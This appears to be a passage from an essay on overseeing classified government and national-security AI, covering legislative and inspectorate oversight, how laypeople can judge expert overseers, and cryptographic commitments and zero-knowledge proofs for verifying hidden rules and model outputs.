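In Just Security, Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes several existing oversight problems worse. Besides deciding whether a secret activity is lawful and sensible, overseers have to judge whether the AI tool complies with the law and how good its recommendations are. Officials can already avoid defending a decision by saying the details are classified, and a model that nobody can explain gives them another way to do so.

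Deeks suggests that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a statute modelled on the law on covert action. Under that law the president must approve each covert operation in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. A similar rule for AI would put a senior official's name on a system before anything went wrong, making it easier to establish who is responsible for it.

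If Congress can't agree on such a statute, she thinks it should at least require regular reports on national security AI. It could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Within the executive branch, several agencies could review high-risk tools together. Presidents Barack Obama and Joe Biden set up similar joint reviews for targeted killings.

Permanent staff may be the most useful of these ideas, because a committee that can't tell a good test from a bad one won't learn much from extra reports. Congress had its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

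Deeks also expects foreign allies and technology companies to act as checks, since they often know about secret programmes and have something the government needs. The evidence for this is mixed. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli defence unit after press reports about surveillance, but Anthropic told a court that it couldn't see what military users typed into Claude. The European Union has some leverage over PCLOB's future, because the board helps review the safeguards behind an agreement that lets companies send Europeans' data to the United States. That leverage is unlikely to help people whose complaints don't involve European data.

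### The 2024 rules on national security AI

An overseer also has to know which systems exist. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security that could have helped. It banned some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and other safeguards for uses it classed as high-impact.

Each agency covered by the framework had to list its high-impact uses of AI every year and describe each one, including its purpose, expected benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. The agencies sent the lists to the president's national security adviser and did not have to publish them. The lists were the secret counterpart of the federal AI inventory, which leaves out national security systems.

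An inspector could use such a list to choose which systems to examine. Without one, a cleared overseer, like a citizen, may be unable to ask about a model because nobody has told them it exists.

The framework's status has been uncertain since January 2025. Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and told officials to review the policies made under that order, then suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own. His instructions didn't name the framework. Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies still make the lists, and the framework never required agencies to tell the public.

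### British intelligence agencies

Unlike PCLOB, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can block surveillance warrants. Under a 2016 law, a minister's warrant for the most intrusive kinds of surveillance normally takes effect only if a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, approves it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff also inspect the agencies afterwards.

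The commissioner has been willing to criticise the agencies. In 2019, court documents revealed that MI5, the domestic security service, had stored people's data without the safeguards the law required. The commissioner at the time, Adrian Fulford, called its conduct "undoubtedly unlawful". But his inspectors learned of the problem only when MI5 reported it, years after it began. Until then, judges had approved warrants believing that MI5 was handling data properly, the same kind of mistake the surveillance court in Washington had made.

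Much less is known about the agencies' AI. The campaign group Privacy International examined it in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. The study concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to sift large amounts of public and private data, and that their tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, track movements and identify targets. It also concludes that British agencies work with "few guardrails or consequences".

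Some of the evidence for these claims is solid, such as the 330 million pounds the government has allotted over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology. The claims about particular uses are largely inference, and Privacy International acknowledges that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries' practices and from what AI tools can do. A commercial tool's ability to judge the mood of social media posts is weak evidence that MI5 uses it for that. The study's criticism of the law is easier to check, because the exemptions for intelligence agencies are in published statutes.

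The agencies themselves confirm the more ordinary uses. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote that their staff used AI to summarise material, come up with ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. In 2021 GCHQ, which intercepts communications, published a paper on AI ethics that described how AI could help it fight cyber attacks, child abuse and trafficking. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, an outside study that GCHQ commissioned from RUSI, drew on consultations with the agencies, companies and civil society groups. It found that none of the uses it identified could replace human judgement. None of these accounts gives an error rate for a particular tool.

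The commissioner's annual reports add figures on warrants and describe errors and inspections. They are much better evidence than the agencies' own promises, and they show that "few guardrails" is an exaggeration if it refers to data collection. They contain far less information about the accuracy of any model.

Privacy International has a stronger case about what happens to data after collection. A judge may approve the interception of a set of messages without considering every model that might later analyse them. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) studied how much automated analysis intrudes on privacy, which matters more as software processes material that analysts would not have had time to read. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, adopting a version of the "light touch" regime that Anderson (2023) had conditionally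 endorsed in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*.

*Global AI frameworks and regulation*, by New Zealand's intelligence watchdog, IGIS, says that the inspector-general planned to review the AI tools that the country's intelligence agencies use or intend to use. This first paper covers the rules and public information. A second was to examine the agencies' own use, where an inspector with access to the tools wouldn't have to rely on sales material.

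### How a layperson can judge an expert

Citizens who read conflicting accounts by PCLOB and a court, or by a campaign group and a commissioner, have to decide whom to believe about things they can't check. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree.

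A novice can listen to the experts' arguments and notice who answers objections and who avoids them. She can find out whether other experts agree, check each expert's qualifications and reputation, and ask whether either has an interest in the answer. She can also look at how often each has been right before. Goldman thought track records especially useful because some expert claims become easy to check later. For example, a novice who can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

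Goldman warns against simply counting the experts on each side. If a follower would agree with a leader whatever the leader said, the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all secret programmes are sound. If an overseer approves 95% of sound programmes and 90% of flawed ones, its approval raises the chance that a programme is sound to only 51%. If a stricter overseer approves 90% of sound programmes and 30% of flawed ones, its approval raises the chance to 75%. Approval from three such strict overseers, each judging independently, would raise it to 96%. If two of them just copied the first, it would stay at 75%.

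The surveillance court's 30 or so renewals are therefore much weaker evidence than 30 separate opinions would be. The judges did some thinking of their own, but each could rely on earlier approvals and heard from the same side.

### Five tests for an overseer

Goldman's list leads to four tests for an overseer. The first is independence, both in its interests and in how it reached its view. The second is technical skill, which corresponds to qualifications on Goldman's list. The third is freedom to publish, because citizens can compare arguments only if they can read them. The fourth is a record of adverse findings, which shows that the overseer can criticise the programmes it oversees. Secret programmes require a fifth test, access, because their overseers see only what someone shows them. Goldman didn't need this test because rival scientists can usually examine the same phenomena.

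| Test | Surveillance court, before the 2013 leak | PCLOB, in its 2014 report |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The government's applications and witnesses | Classified files, briefings and a demonstration |
| Independence | Judges with lifetime appointments | Members from both parties, with weak protection from removal |
| Technical skill | Specialist lawyers, with government experts | Lawyers, who also consulted outside technologists |
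| Freedom to publish | Almost none in practice | A full public report, after a classification review |
| Adverse findings | Reprimanded the NSA in 2009, in secret | Found the programme illegal and of minimal value |

The court does better on independence, since a president can't dismiss a federal judge for an unwelcome ruling, but that independence didn't make up for one-sided hearings and secret opinions. An overseer that fails badly on one test can be a poor guide even if it does well on the others. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, for example, may have skilled staff and good access, but citizens learn little from its work if officials stop it publishing the results.

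An overseer should not get credit just for being negative, either, since one that condemned every programme would be as uninformative as one that approved them all. PCLOB's findings against the phone records programme are more convincing because six months later it judged the core of the Section 702 programme lawful and valuable.

### Whether citizens can check the tests

A sceptic could reply that a citizen who can't inspect a secret programme can't inspect an overseer's access to it either. PCLOB wrote that the intelligence agencies had cooperated fully, but its members could not have known about a file that nobody mentioned. A second overseer could check the first, but then the citizen would have to trust the second.

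The objection is largely right about access, but it is much weaker against the other tests, because they depend mostly on public facts. Anyone can find out how many members an overseer has (PCLOB has one), who appoints them, who can dismiss them, whether the overseer employs engineers and whether it has ever published a finding that embarrassed the government. These facts can show that an overseer isn't in a position to do its job, though they can't prove that it is good.

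Some verdicts can also be checked later. Three appeals judges who heard both sides agreed in 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the phone records programme. The finding on usefulness also had support from a separate panel that Obama had appointed, with its own access to classified information, which concluded in December 2013 that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks. One of its five members, Michael Morell, had been deputy director of the CIA, so he had little obvious reason to belittle an intelligence programme.

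Goldman claimed only that laypeople sometimes have good grounds for preferring one expert to another. Laypeople don't yet have much evidence for judging overseers of classified AI. Few overseers have published a verdict on a particular system, so their records on surveillance are the nearest available evidence. But a lawyer who was right about the meaning of "relevant" may still be unable to tell whether a model's error rate comes from a fair test.

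## Cryptographic proofs that a hidden system follows its rules

When an overseer with security clearance inspects a secret model, citizens have to take her word for what she found. With cryptography, an agency can instead publish a short code or proof about a rule it keeps hidden, and anyone can check it. Most of the mathematics is decades old, but governments have hardly used it to show how they make decisions.

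### Fixing a rule in advance

The basic tool is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. One widely used hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code.

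A hash alone would not hide a simple rule. If a tax office hashed the score at which it opens a fraud inquiry, and scores ran from 1 to 100, anyone could hash all 100 numbers and see which one matched. The office would therefore add a long random number to the score before hashing. The resulting code is called a commitment. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) compares it to a sealed envelope, because outsiders can't see the contents and the office can't change them.

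A tax office could use a commitment like this:

1. It finishes its fraud model and adds a random number to the file.
2. It hashes the two together and publishes the code somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
3. It scores claims with the model, keeping the file and the random number secret.
4. A claimant sues a year later, and the court orders the office to hand over both in private.
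5. The court's expert hashes them and compares the result with the published code.

If the codes match, the office had committed to that exact file a year earlier. The expert can then run the claimant's details through the model and check whether it gives the score she received.

The office could still publish a meaningless code or say it had lost the random number. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then punish the office and assume the missing file would have counted against it.

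Commitments would also improve official registers and take almost no effort to add. When ICE changed its description of the Hurricane Score's inputs, readers couldn't tell whether it had rebuilt the model or only reworded the entry. If both entries had carried the same commitment, readers would have known that the model file was unchanged.

### Opening a sample of decisions

An agency can commit to its decisions as well as its rule. Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions in a year and keeps a record of each. It makes a commitment to each record, hashes the commitments in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one code remains. Publishing that code commits the office to all the records. To open a record later, the office gives an auditor the record, its random number and about 17 other codes, and the auditor checks that hashing them together produces the published code.

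The auditor picks 300 records at random, and the office opens them. If 1% of all the decisions are faulty, each record she picks has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that she sees no faulty ones is:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If she finds no faults, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the decisions are faulty. This works only if the office publishes its code before it learns which records she will choose. Otherwise it could correct those 300 and leave the rest alone.

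A sample of 300 will often miss rarer faults. If only 0.1% of decisions are faulty, the auditor has a 74% chance of missing them all, and she would need about 3,000 records to cut that to 5%. Rare faults can still do serious harm to a small group. Suppose the office makes 200 faulty decisions, all within a group of 1,000 recent migrants. A sample of 300 from all claimants has a 55% chance of including none of the 200, but a sample of 300 from the migrants alone would include about 60.

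### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

Opening a record lets the auditor read someone's file, whereas a zero-knowledge proof shows her only that a statement about the file is true.

In a standard teaching example, Anna tells Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of two balls is red and the other green. They look identical to him. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If she is right all 20 times, Ben has good reason to believe that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

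Modern versions replace the repeated questions with a single file that anyone can check. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that her income is below a $30,000 limit for a benefit without revealing what she earns. With an opaque system, the agency instead has the secret and citizens want the proof.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the agency make separate cryptographic commitments to its rule, the person's data and the outcome for each decision. The agency would then prove that applying the rule to the data gives the outcome. If every decision refers to the same commitment for the rule, people know that the agency used the same rule for everyone, even though they can't read it.

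The agency could also prove that a score would have been the same if the person's gender were different. Lighthouse Reports needed a copy of Rotterdam's model to run a similar test.

### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues applied these tools to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants about 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Some applicants suspect the State Department of choosing favourites. Winners may face reprisals from people who think they earned their visas by secretly helping the United States.

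Publishing the lottery software would not be enough for outsiders to check the results. The software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would produce different winners. The department also can't publish the applications, because applicants want their privacy.

In the proposed design, the department commits to its software well before the draw and also commits to all the applications. A single random number, the seed, determines the whole draw, so anyone with the software, the applications and the seed would get the same winners. The seed combines numbers from a public ceremony, a number the department fixed earlier and details from the applications, which prevents the department from steering the result. Finally, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produced the announced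 winners.

The department could still add fake applicants and give any visas they won to people it favoured. Kroll and colleagues admit this is hard to prevent, though they think methods from secure electronic voting could help.

The design also depends on someone checking the software against the statute. In the 2012 lottery, the State Department first announced incorrect results, partly because of programming errors. A proof would have confirmed that the faulty program had produced them. The department does not appear to have adopted the design.

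### Sealed surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a working prototype for making sealed court orders more accountable. US judges approve orders that let law enforcement agencies obtain people's data from technology companies. They often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out, and then forget to unseal them. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016. One of the prototype's designers was Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s.

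The system uses a public ledger, a list that participants can add to but nobody can delete from. When a judge signs an order, the judge posts a commitment to the order and the date when its secrecy should end. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a proof that the request matches an order. The company checks the order against the ledger, then posts a commitment to the data it supplied and a proof that it stayed within the order. The public can't read the orders but can see that they exist, which makes each one a shallow secret instead of a deep one.

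This could have stopped a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A company that checked the ledger would have found no judge's commitment matching the forged orders.

The prototype also adds up judges' figures without revealing any of them. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 4. The first splits her 7 into three random-looking numbers, 52, −80 and 35, and sends one to each of three courts. The second splits his 4 into −19, 61 and −38 and does the same. Each court adds the two numbers it received. The results are 33, −19 and −3, which sum to 11, and no court has learned either judge's figure. The real design uses 12 appeals courts, and the figures stay secret unless someone compromises all 12.

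| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches a particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders, without revealing which | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

These delays are trivial for a process that often takes hours or days. More complicated statistics, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, took much longer to compute. Frankle and colleagues simulated the courts on one computer with invented figures, so they didn't test whether a thousand real judges would use the system reliably.

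The proofs they tested also established only narrow facts, for instance that the email address in a request matched the one in an order. The proofs did not show that the judge had a good reason to approve the order.

Frankle and colleagues suggest using the same approach for the secret US surveillance court. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) had already described a system in which even the rules stay secret. If the NSA had needed to post a proof of approval for each number it checked calls against in its phone records programme, it could not have included the thousands that officials had never properly approved. But it could also have given citizens a valid proof that it was collecting everyone's records as the court had ordered, even though an appeals court later found the programme unlawful.

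### Proofs for machine learning models

A proof about a machine learning model has to cover all the arithmetic behind the model's answer. Until recently, this made proofs far too slow for large language models, which generate text. *ZKTorch* (2025) reported that general-purpose methods could take hundreds of hours to prove one answer from a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Specialised methods were faster. One of them, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a model of that size in tests described in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

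Proving was slow even for small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues presented a proof method for models about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *zkComposer* (2026) reported that this method took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, or pieces of words. The model had produced its response in less than a tenth of a second, so proving took about 1,560 times as long.

Two systems published in November 2026 changed this considerably. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a rival system and compared the two. The speeds below come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

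| System | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | Roughly 0.1 billion | 0.4 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | Yes |

With Sable, proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and with FlashProve it takes 70 to 95 times as long, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A FlashProve proof also checks only one token by default, while Sable checks the whole reply.

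Both systems produce proofs about a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original about 86% of the time. An agency would have to use the simplified version for its real decisions, because otherwise the proof would be about a different model.

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated such proofs as still needing research and development because of the cost of proving answers from the most advanced models. None of the four vendors it studied offered them. That assessment still seems right for a chatbot with millions of users, but it looks out of date for a benefits office. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 100,000 decisions of that length would cost about $6,400, and a sample of 300 about $19. Since Sable isn't zero-knowledge, the office could safely show those proofs only to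 an auditor it trusted with the files.

Sampling can further reduce the computation that proofs require. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's whole calculation and then proves only some of its layers (successive stages), chosen at random. The method has been run on models with up to 70 billion parameters. If a proof covers 8 of 80 layers, someone who cheats in one layer has a 90% chance of escaping detection on a single answer. If they cheat on 30 answers, their chance of never being caught falls to about 4%.

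Many of the models that governments use to assess claimants are much smaller than any of these. Rotterdam's welfare model, for example, combined decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that also combines decision trees, and lets an agency prove that it trained a committed model on a committed set of data. Such a proof would not have revealed how few young people Rotterdam's data contained, but the city could have separately proved that number without releasing anyone's record.

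*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. Such a proof shows that a committed model was trained on committed data without revealing either.

No government appears to have published a proof of this kind for a model it uses to make decisions about people. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

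### Limits, and what defenders say

The department running Robodebt could have committed to income averaging in 2015 and proved that it applied the same formula to everyone, and the debts would still have been false. Kroll and colleagues accept that verifying software does not show whether its rule is lawful or good policy. They reply that an agency can prove other properties too, including some kinds of non-discrimination, and that a commitment preserves the rule for a court to examine. This is a good answer where people agree on what to measure, but it would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS, in which both sides had the figures and disagreed about which kind of fairness mattered.

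A proof also doesn't show whether the data are true. If a clerk types an income of 13,000 dollars instead of 1,300, the agency can correctly prove that it applied its rule to 13,000. The agency could give each claimant her own record and the codes linking it to the published commitment, so that she could look for mistakes. That would help her catch a wrong income, but it would do little for someone whose record contains an informant's tip, because the agency would not show her the tip.

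These proofs can't stop an agency from running a second system that it never commits to. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't force people to record what they do, but they argue that agencies and companies can see each other's conduct and have reasons to report a mismatch, and that judges can check the ledger when the data become evidence in court. They concede that these checks fail if an agency and a company collude and the data never reach a court. An intelligence agency that runs its own model on its own data doesn't need a company to collude with, so the proofs offer almost no protection against deep secrets.

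An agency must also be willing to produce proofs, or the law must require it to. Frankle and colleagues tried to win over cautious courts by letting them choose how much to reveal, but US courts do not appear to have adopted their system. In an LSE blog post, Kroll argues that agencies can design systems so that regulators or the public can check important properties without seeing the code or data. If he is right, an agency that refuses can't as easily argue that disclosure would help cheats. It could still object to the cost of full proofs, particularly if it had to redesign an old system. That objection doesn't apply to commitments, so a legislature could require those first.

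Most citizens can't read a zero-knowledge proof, so they have to trust experts. Defenders of these proofs can point out that the experts don't need security clearance or the agency's permission. Anyone competent can run the check and publish any flaw they find. This is an advantage over relying on one overseer with clearance.

Citizens still need someone to explain exactly what the agency has proved, because a press release could easily present proof that a request matches an order as proof that the surveillance was lawful.

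The proofs also depend on the underlying cryptography. Those in Frankle and colleagues' prototype rely on elliptic curves of roughly the size that outside experts suspected of weakness in December 2026. Anyone who broke those curves could forge proofs of false statements, though genuine proofs would still not reveal their secrets. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead.
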